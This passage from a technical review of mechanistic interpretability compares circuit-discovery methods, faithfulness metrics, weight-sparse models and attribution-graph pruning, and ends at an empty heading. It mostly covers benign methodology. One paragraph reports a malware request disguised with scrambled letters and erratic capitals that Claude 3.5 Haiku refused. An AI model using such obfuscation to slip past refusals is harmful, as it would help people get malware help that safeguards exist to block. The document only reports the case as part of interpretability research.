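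Haider and colleagues had to convert between node circuits and edge circuits. For the edge methods, they counted a node as removed only if it had no edges left, and a head as present only if it kept its value input. They also removed isolated groups of nodes. For their own method, they assumed that every remaining node was connected to every later one, which gives an upper limit on the number of edges. When they pruned the edges of a node circuit for IOI, the fraction of edges kept fell from 6.6 to 2.9 per cent, and accuracy fell from 98.4 to 96.1 per cent.

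Disconnected edges add to a circuit's size without affecting its output. An edge into a node with no path to the output has no effect. Neither does an edge from a node that no path from the input reaches, because that node receives only values from the altered prompt and so outputs the same value that an ablated edge would carry. If a ranking keeps 1,000 edges and 150 of them are disconnected in one of these ways, removing them leaves a circuit of 850 edges with the same faithfulness.

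### Scores over many sizes

Mueller and colleagues measure normalised faithfulness at many circuit sizes rather than one, and summarise the resulting curve with two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

Suppose two methods give these curves, with straight lines between the points.

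| Fraction of edges kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area under each segment is its width multiplied by its average height. For method A,

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.07

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.25

Method B has a CPR of 0.91 and a CMD of 0.09. Method A is better on CPR because it finds circuits that outperform the full model. Method B's circuits stay closer to the full model, so it is better on CMD. If neither curve rose above 1, CPR and CMD would add up to 1 and rank the methods in the same order.

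On a linear axis like this one, both areas give very little weight to small circuits. Suppose one method's faithfulness rises in a straight line to 1 at 1 per cent of the edges, another's does so at 5 per cent, and both stay there. Their CMDs are 0.005 and 0.025. In GPT-2 small, this gap of 0.02 is the difference between 325 edges and about 1,625, which matters a great deal to someone trying to read the circuit.

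### Choosing edges by integer programming

MIB's greedy procedure adds edges one at a time, so it can miss a better combination. Suppose a circuit can have only two edges, and there are two possible paths from input to output. The path through node A has an edge into A with a score of 1 and an edge from A to the output with a score of 5. The corresponding scores for the path through node B are 6 and 4. Working backwards from the output, a greedy search first takes the edge with a score of 5. It can then complete only the path through A, which has a total score of 6, although the path through B has a total of 10.

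*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming. Each edge gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and a solver maximises the total score of the chosen edges within a fixed size limit. Every node in use, apart from the input and the output, must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

They combined this with two other changes. For CMD, they reserved a share of the budget for edges with positive scores, because ranking edges by absolute score often selected too many edges that made the right answer less likely. For CPR, they recomputed each edge's score on ten random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and kept only edges whose scores were consistently positive or negative. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1 per cent of edges with non-negligible scores changed sign between samples.

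The test scores below are for the chosen combinations and the greedy baseline. The Qwen model has about 0.5 billion parameters and the Gemma model has about 2 billion. The science questions come from the easy part of a school-level question set.

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
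| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Test scores improved in only four of six cases on each measure, although Nikankin and colleagues describe improvements on almost all models and tasks. CMD fell by 1 to 5 per cent where it improved, but rose by 16 per cent on IOI in Gemma-2.

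Integer programming probably contributed little to the CPR gains. On the validation data, bootstrapping alone improved CPR in all six cases, while integer programming alone made it worse in four. But bootstrapping is sensitive to its settings. On multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, increasing the number of resamples from 5 to 15 reduced validation CPR from 1.39 to 1.08, a much larger change than the test gain of 0.03.

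The filter is also less strict than its nominal 95 per cent level. The spread of an edge's scores across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in its average, but Nikankin and colleagues also divide that spread by √10. This makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be, so more edges with unstable scores pass.

The solver found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but these sets were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the edge scores are a weak point, since better selection can't improve faithfulness much if the scores poorly reflect what each edge does. The solver also becomes slow on large graphs, so they tested only some of the benchmark's models and tasks.

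### Three methods at one faithfulness target

A simpler comparison is to set a minimum faithfulness and ask which method reaches it with the fewest edges. Khadka did this for ten tasks in GPT-2 small, with faithfulness defined as

f = 1 − KL / KL with every edge ablated

and a target of at least 0.9. If ablating every edge gives a KL divergence of 4 nats, the target allows up to 0.4.

Khadka compared ACDC and EAP-IG with a policy, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to prune graphs. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges from one node, or stops. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target set for each task. Khadka trained it on variants of three tasks and then applied it to seven new ones, with brief extra training on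 each.

The table gives the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets. The EAP-IG circuits use scores based on logit differences.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Python documentation | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
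| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
| Acronyms | 103 (0.94) | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |

On eight tasks, ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target of 0.9. On acronyms, EAP-IG needed three fewer edges than ACDC. No circuit in the table met the target on countries and capitals, but EAP-IG reached 0.92 with 3,000 edges when Khadka based its scores on KL divergence.

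The methods shared a target but stopped at different levels of faithfulness, so their circuit sizes are not exactly comparable. On gendered pronouns, for instance, the policy's circuit is almost six times as large as ACDC's, but its faithfulness is 0.99 rather than 0.94. The higher faithfulness may require some of those extra edges. Khadka also tried only three thresholds for ACDC, and the EAP-IG sizes are all round numbers, so intermediate settings might have given smaller circuits that still met the target.

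ACDC needed about 3,400 to 20,000 runs of the model per task to find its small circuits. The policy needed about 2,500, but the extra training added roughly 40,000 for each new task, and the original training took about 600,000. Once EAP-IG has scored the edges, selecting them needs no further runs. Khadka acknowledges that the policy neither uses the least compute nor finds the smallest circuits, and presents it as evidence that a pruning procedure can transfer to new tasks.

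The choice of tasks also favours small circuits. In induction, one of the best-understood behaviours of language models, a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Khadka left this task out because the candidate set had to grow to about 16,000 edges, half the graph, before it contained a faithful circuit.

### Faithfulness at extreme sparsity

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, train weights on all the nodes or edges at once, using noise instead of altered prompts. For a head with activation h, the altered model uses

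λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's activations, and λ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty on the information that passes through. The heads or edges with the highest weights then form the circuit.

On Greater-Than, the node circuits matched ACDC's when they had more than about 70 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but were worse with fewer. Below about 45 heads, every version of the method that Bian and colleagues tested had a high KL divergence. They consider circuits this small less meaningful because such circuits no longer preserve the model's abilities.

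Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is difficult because many years are correct answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because their edge circuits did well on the same task, with a KL divergence below 0.15 even with very few edges left. A more likely reason is that removing a head removes all its edges, including any the task needs, whereas edge pruning can keep one useful edge from each of many heads.

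They also tested GPT-2 XL, whose graph has 2,235,025 edges. The circuits they compared had 30,000 to 70,000 edges. This is only 1.3 to 3.1 per cent of the graph, but about as many edges as one or two complete graphs of GPT-2 small.

### What "minimal" means

Many papers define a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful enough, but their methods don't search all subgraphs. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six nodes compute:

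- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise
- v₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. v₂ and v₃ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
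| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

In the locally minimal circuit, removing either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which gives the right output. The subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit but has twice as many parts as v₁ alone.

Greedy pruning gives weak guarantees. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass through the parts reaches a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts. This could mean about a billion tests for GPT-2 small's edges.

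One pass does give a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary task scores aren't monotonic, because some heads lower the score of the right answer. Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter test can be, one that requires the circuit to be both input-robust and patching-robust, as defined earlier. This test is monotonic if the region that supplies the replacement values includes the whole region of inputs and any combination of those values is allowed.

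A monotonic test also makes it possible to calculate a lower limit on circuit size. The calculation uses blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the full network fails the test without a group, that group is a blocking set, because every smaller circuit without it fails too. Suppose the blocking sets found so far are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}. The smallest selection with at least one part from each is A and C, so no faithful circuit can have fewer than two parts. If the circuit made of A and C passes the test, it is a smallest possible circuit.

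Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image-recognition networks, with blocking sets of up to three parts. In some runs, the size of the greedy circuit matched the lower limit, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. The proofs take a lot of computation, however. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, finding a circuit guaranteed to be faithful over a region of inputs took about 10 minutes, while finding one by testing on samples took 0.3 seconds. The guaranteed circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, and the others averaged 12.6.

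GPT-2 small's graph has almost six trillion possible groups of three edges, and each would need its own proof. For language models, "minimal" therefore usually means "the smallest found". Khadka's IOI circuits have 211, 1,000 and 1,123 edges, depending on the method. The two larger circuits are clearly not the smallest possible for a faithfulness of 0.9, and nobody has shown that the 211-edge circuit is the smallest either.

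## Circuit size in models trained with few nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues train small language models in which most weights are exactly zero, and then look for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks. Pruning an ordinary language model, by contrast, removes edges from a network in which nearly every weight is nonzero.

### Training and pruning

The models are transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. After each training step, the researchers keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes its absolute value larger than a surviving weight's. The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Here, L0 is the number of nonzero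 weights in the whole model.

The model keeps one dense part, a table with a number for every pair of tokens. It adjusts the final scores based only on the last token, so the sparse weights don't have to learn which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The pruning procedure doesn't cover the table, so circuit sizes don't include it. Leaving it out matters little for tasks whose answer depends on text before the last token, since the table doesn't use that text.

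Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. As before, each nonzero weight is an edge, and the nodes are neurons, single reads or writes of the residual stream, and the query, key and value channels of attention heads. To find a circuit, the researchers give every node a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise they mean-ablate it on every prompt and at every token position. Switching a node on or off is an abrupt step with no useful slope, so the training algorithm borrows the slope of a smooth curve. It minimises

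task loss + c × number of nodes kept

The researchers start their search for good settings at c = 0.0001. At this value, removing 100 nodes offsets a rise of 0.01 in the task loss.

They then look for the smallest number of nodes with which the circuit reaches a task loss of 0.15 nats. At that loss, the circuit gives the right continuation a geometric mean probability of about 86 per cent, while guessing evenly between the two continuations would give a loss of 0.69. The researchers also rescale the circuit's final scores, which lowers its loss without adding nodes, and say it is unclear whether this is principled. They try 256 combinations of pruning settings for each model and task, and results improve a great deal during this process, so the reported size depends on a long search.

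Unlike normalised faithfulness, a fixed target loss of 0.15 sets how well the circuit must do the task regardless of how well the full model does it. If the full model has a loss of 0.14, its circuit has to preserve nearly all of its ability. If the full model has a loss of 0.01, the circuit can do considerably worse and still meet the target. Meeting the target is therefore weak evidence that the circuit closely matches the model.

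### Averaging over tasks

The main measure is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks. Gao and colleagues don't explain this choice, but it suits quantities that differ by large factors. Suppose the circuits for three tasks have 10, 100 and 1,000 edges. The geometric mean is the cube root of 10 × 100 × 1,000, which is 100. The arithmetic mean is 370, and most of that comes from the largest circuit. Halving the smallest circuit lowers the arithmetic mean only to 368, while halving the largest lowers it to 203. Either change lowers the geometric mean to 79.

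The geometric mean also makes ratios between models easy to interpret. If one model's circuits are 4, 16 and 64 times smaller than another's on three tasks, its geometric mean is 16 times smaller. But smaller circuits on easy tasks can hide larger ones on hard tasks. Circuits of 5, 100 and 2,000 edges have the same geometric mean as circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000, although they have almost twice as many edges in total.

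### Circuit size against task loss

One of the two trade-offs that Gao and colleagues plot is between circuit size and task loss within a single model. They compared a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, so the two predict ordinary Python code about equally well. For each model, they varied the target task loss and found the smallest circuit they could at each level. More accurate circuits needed more edges in both models, but the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given loss.

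Part of this gap comes from how the researchers count edges. They prune nodes, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons that read from 20 entries of the residual stream. In a dense model, it has 200 edges. If each neuron has nonzero weights from only four of the entries, it has 40 edges, even though the nodes are the same. The dense model might not need all 200 connections either, but node pruning can't remove them one by one. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better, and methods for doing so in dense models already exist. Pruning individual weights in both models would show how much of the 16-fold difference remains.

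The difference is still meaningful. Anyone trying to understand the dense circuit has to account for all 200 connections or show that some don't matter, whereas training the sparse model has already removed connections that would otherwise need this analysis.

### Circuit size against pretraining loss

In the other plot, each point is one model, with its pretraining loss on one axis and its average circuit size at the fixed task loss on the other. Gao and colleagues varied L0 from 0.9 million to 14.8 million while holding the total number of parameters constant. Lowering L0 moved models along the frontier, giving smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss, and so less capability.

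Widening a model's residual stream while keeping its L0 (the number of nonzero weights) fixed reduces both pretraining loss and circuit size, which shifts the frontier between them. The wider model has more possible positions for the same number of nonzero weights, and fewer nonzero weights per neuron. It can represent two concepts with separate neurons where a narrower model might have to combine them.

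Training on more data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. As another measure of interpretability, the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of only two values, to test whether a reader could treat the node as simply on or off. Results were noisy, but with the total number of parameters fixed, models with more nonzero weights (a higher L0) generally tolerated this replacement better. A model with small circuits may therefore still have nodes whose exact activations matter, which makes those nodes harder to explain.

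A similar relation between width and sparsity holds for sparse activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers and the number K of neurons allowed to be active in each layer. The loss was roughly proportional to

M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layer divided by that of the residual stream. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, which a layer about 2.3 times as wide would offset. The weights in these models are dense, though, and the researchers examined circuits in only one of them, so the formula doesn't describe a frontier of circuit size.

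### The string-closing circuit

The best-known circuit from Gao and colleagues decides how to close a string in Python. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

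The head's query, which determines what the head attends to, is nearly constant. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The simple account therefore omits a small part of what the query does elsewhere.

The circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, is much smaller than average. The researchers chose circuits that looked simple and removed unnecessary nodes by hand. In the plot of circuit size against pretraining loss, average circuit size ranges from hundreds to thousands of edges.

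The count of 9 also leaves out 32 other edges attached to the circuit's core. A reader who knew nothing about the task would have to sort through all 41 edges to find the 9 that close strings. Gao and colleagues also counted the attached edges for two other circuits, one that tracks whether a variable is a string or a set and one that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

| Task | Main parts | Their edges to the rest of the network | Could one understand it without task data? |
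|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly not |
| Closing a list | 6 channels | 283 | Probably not |

The last column gives the researchers' own judgement. For the list task, a simplified diagram has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits 59 neurons and attention channels with another 1,217 edges. Since a small circuit can be part of a much larger set of connections, it is useful to also report the total number of edges attached to the circuit's parts. This number helps indicate how hard the circuit would be to find for someone who didn't already know what to look for.

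### What a single weight does

A task circuit can't show what the remaining 32 edges do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines nonzero weights one at a time to find which inputs each one matters for, across the whole range of training text.

The researchers set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that checks, for example, whether the current token is "import" or "from". To score a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the rise to 0.00004, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only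 where the rule doesn't apply recovers 10 per cent, the score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, both of which are 0.9.

A rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to at most half of all tokens. A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its best rule also scores reliably well on ten text samples not used to choose the rule. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust |
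|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Both come from Drori's 2026 replication of the weight-sparse work, which also raises doubts about the pruning method. The sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. The four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, but their rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points, so the 15 per cent figure is not a fixed property of the network.

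These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, but the study counts those weights as trivially interpretable when it concludes that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. About 98 per cent of the sparse story model's weights are zero, so a matrix of a million weights has about 20,000 nonzero ones. At the table's rate, about 1,900 of those have a robust rule and 18,100 don't. A dense matrix of the same size would have about 15,000 with a robust rule and 985,000 without, so sparse training helps here mainly by leaving far fewer weights unexplained.

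A dense model also spreads its computation over more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure, and some of the difference in the table may come from measurement noise. Among weights with large effects, about a quarter passed the test in the sparse models, but the dense models had hardly any such weights to compare. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most use only a single token, so a weight that depends on whether the text is inside an open string would probably fail the test even if its role were simple.

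### Removing the circuit

Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit is necessary for its task by ablating the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact. The task loss rose sharply, and slightly more when they ablated larger circuits. This is good evidence that the nodes are necessary for the task, but not that they are specific to it.

They also used the circuit for closing lists to predict mistakes by the full model. An attention head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and it did start to close long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, making the model use too many. Neither circuit size nor task loss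 would have revealed these failures, so the predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than the edge count.

Later results on necessity are less favourable. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse model about the size of GPT-2 small to compare with their own method. Removing its circuits lowered the task score, as expected, on the Greater-Than and gendered-pronoun tasks, but had almost no effect or raised the score on IOI and Python documentation.

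This isn't a close replication. About 32 per cent of the weights in the transformer's layers were nonzero, many times the share in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the activations were not sparse. Yan and colleagues also ranked nodes by a gradient estimate instead of training masks, and Gao and colleagues found that trained masks gave much smaller circuits than a ranking of this kind. The model may also have been poor at the two tasks, in which case its score could not have fallen much. Still, the result does show that training with sparse weights doesn't guarantee circuits that pass a necessity test.

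### Cost and scale

Although the sparse and dense models in the 16-fold comparison had equal pretraining losses, Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Much of this is due to hardware. Graphics processors multiply matrices quickly by working on solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply solid blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that could handle scattered weights. Training also computes updates for the zeroed weights, and many neurons end up never active. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They don't expect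 anyone to train a leading model this way. Their more modest aim, stated in their announcement of the work, is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The researchers also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Yan and colleagues' sparse model had 26.8 million, more than any model in the frontier plot, but it doesn't extend that frontier because it was trained on ordinary web text instead of Python, and its circuits come from different tasks and a different pruning method.

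*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also uses much milder sparsity. It follows the same training rule, but a quarter of the weights are nonzero in the model used for its main comparison, partly to keep the graphs readable without making the circuits too small to compare. "Weight-sparse" can therefore mean anything from one nonzero weight in 1,000 to about one in three, so a circuit size is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives this share.

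### Bridges to a dense model

A circuit of 9 edges in a model trained to be sparse is not direct evidence of how an ordinary (dense) model does the same task. Gao and colleagues propose linking the two with bridges, which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. Each bridge sits before an attention or MLP layer, and every such layer has one. Its encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

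Training penalises errors in both translations. It also runs mixtures of the two models, such as one that starts in the dense model and crosses a bridge to finish in the sparse one, and penalises the KL divergence of their predictions from the dense model's. If each layer can come from either model, L layers allow 2^L mixtures, but training uses only those that switch once.

In their test, they changed one node of a sparse circuit and used a bridge to make the matching change in a four-layer dense model. The node represented the type of quotation mark that opened a string. Moving the node's value from that of a double mark toward that of a single mark made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

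These experiments show that the dense model responds to a direction taken from the sparse circuit, but not that it normally relies on that direction. A model may respond to an artificial change along a direction it hardly uses. If the circuit describes the dense model, removing the translated nodes from the dense model should destroy the behaviour, and keeping only those nodes should preserve it. The edges also need a test, because the two models could match before and after each layer but compute the steps in between differently. If the sparse circuit has an edge of strength 0.5 between two nodes, raising the dense counterpart of the earlier node by 1 should raise the counterpart of the later one by about 0.5.

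Even if a bridged circuit passed all of these tests, its edge count would measure the length of a description, not the number of connections the dense model uses. The dense model might use thousands of weights to do what the sparse model does with nine. Passing the tests would still show that the dense model's behaviour has a short and accurate description, which is worth knowing.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. The same tokens tend to be hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But both findings concern behaviour, and different mechanisms could produce the same mistakes.

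Yan and colleagues need no bridge because they start from the dense model's own weights. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others, so one can count its edges and ablate it. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the approximation errors built up and the loss reached 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. Their sparse model trained from scratch reached about the same loss, 3.45, but used more than 100 times as much text.

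This further training weakens the link to the original model because it rewards good next-token predictions without requiring the layers to keep computing what they computed before. The researchers measured circuits against the replacement model's score, so a good result shows that a circuit explains the replacement. Whether it also explains GPT-2 small depends on how much the training changed the replacement's computations, which can't be determined from a similar loss.

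## Pruned attribution graphs and their scores

In Anthropic's circuit tracing, researchers also study a replacement for the original model, but they make a new one for each prompt and correct it so that its output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. They then draw an attribution graph of the replacement, whose edges show how much each active part contributes to later parts and to the model's prediction. The full graph is too large to read, so they prune it and measure how much of the computation the remaining graph accounts for.

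### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on a prompt and then make three changes:

1. They replace each MLP layer's output with the CLT's reconstruction.
2. They add back the difference between the reconstruction and the true output.
3. They freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives each token) and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at their values from the original run.

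The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model regardless of the CLT's quality. Even a CLT with no active latents would match, because the corrections would supply everything.

The graph has four types of node. Token embedding nodes are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the start of the residual stream. Each latent has a node at every position where it is active. Each error node represents the correction to one MLP output at one position. The output nodes are the logits of the most likely next tokens, with enough tokens included to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten.

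The weight of an edge between two latents is the same kind as in a transcoder graph, but it also includes routes through attention heads. Freezing attention and normalisation makes these routes linear, so the weights of a latent's incoming edges add up to its value before the activation function. For example, weights of 3, 1 and −0.5 give a value of 3.5.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for the method. It notes that these edge weights are exact, whereas gradient methods for graphs of SAE latents only estimate them. The weights are exact only for the frozen replacement model, however, because changing a latent in the original model can also change where later heads attend.

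### Influence and pruning

A latent may have a weak direct edge to the output but a strong effect through other latents. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate each node's influence on the output through all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of its paths to the output.

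If S is the matrix of normalised edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then

influence matrix = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. S covers paths with one edge, S² covers paths with two, and so on. If there are several output nodes, the influence scores are averages weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the only output logit takes 0.6 of its input from latent A and 0.4 from latent B. B takes half of its input from A and half from an error node, and A takes all of its input from one token embedding. The influences are:

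- A: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- B: 0.4
- Error node: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- Token embedding: 0.8, all of it through A

Taking absolute values affects these scores when some edges are negative. If a node has incoming edges of 3 and −2, their shares are 60 and 40 per cent, so both are given influence even though they largely cancel out. The paper also allows setting negative edges to zero, which would make the shares 100 and 0 per cent but ignore suppression altogether.

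To prune the nodes, the algorithm ranks them by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones up to a set share of the total influence, 80 per cent by default. It then recalculates influence and scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it leads into. It keeps the highest-scoring edges, which together make up about 98 per cent of the total score.

The 80 per cent threshold applies to the nodes' summed influence, not to the share of the output that the graph explains. In the example, the token embedding and A have 1.6 of the total influence of 2.2, or 73 per cent, and adding B would bring the share to 91 per cent. The algorithm therefore drops B and the error node, leaving a single path that supplies only 60 per cent of the logit's input. The total counts the same influence more than once, because everything that reaches the logit from the token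 also passes through A. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable.

### Completeness and replacement

The completeness score measures how much of each node's input comes from latents or token embeddings rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes with influential nodes weighted more heavily. This differs from the completeness of a circuit under ablation. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output comes from paths that run from the token embeddings through latents alone.

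completeness = sum of (influence × share of input not from errors) / sum of influence

replacement = influence of embeddings / (influence of embeddings + influence of error nodes)

The completeness sums cover only nodes that have inputs. We give the logit a weight equal to its probability, as the pruning algorithm does when scoring edges, and assume this probability is 1.

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
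|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 2.0 |

The completeness score is 2.0/2.2 = 0.91, and the replacement score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80.

The gap between the two scores can be much larger in a deeper graph. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Suppose each node in a chain takes 80 per cent of its input from the node before it and 20 per cent from an error node. Completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, because it is measured at each step separately. The replacement score falls from 0.80 for a chain with one edge to 0.41 for four edges and 0.11 for ten. In the ten-edge chain, nearly nine tenths of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

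Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, a malware request written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. They suggest that the CLT did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text.

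For a pruned graph, both scores count removed nodes as errors. Dropping B from the example lowers completeness to 0.75 and replacement to 0.60. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interactive attribution graphs, uses stricter versions of both scores. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these versions credit only latents that belong to a group in the chosen subgraph. They therefore depend partly on how many latents someone has grouped and can't be compared directly with a full graph's scores.

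### Graph size after pruning

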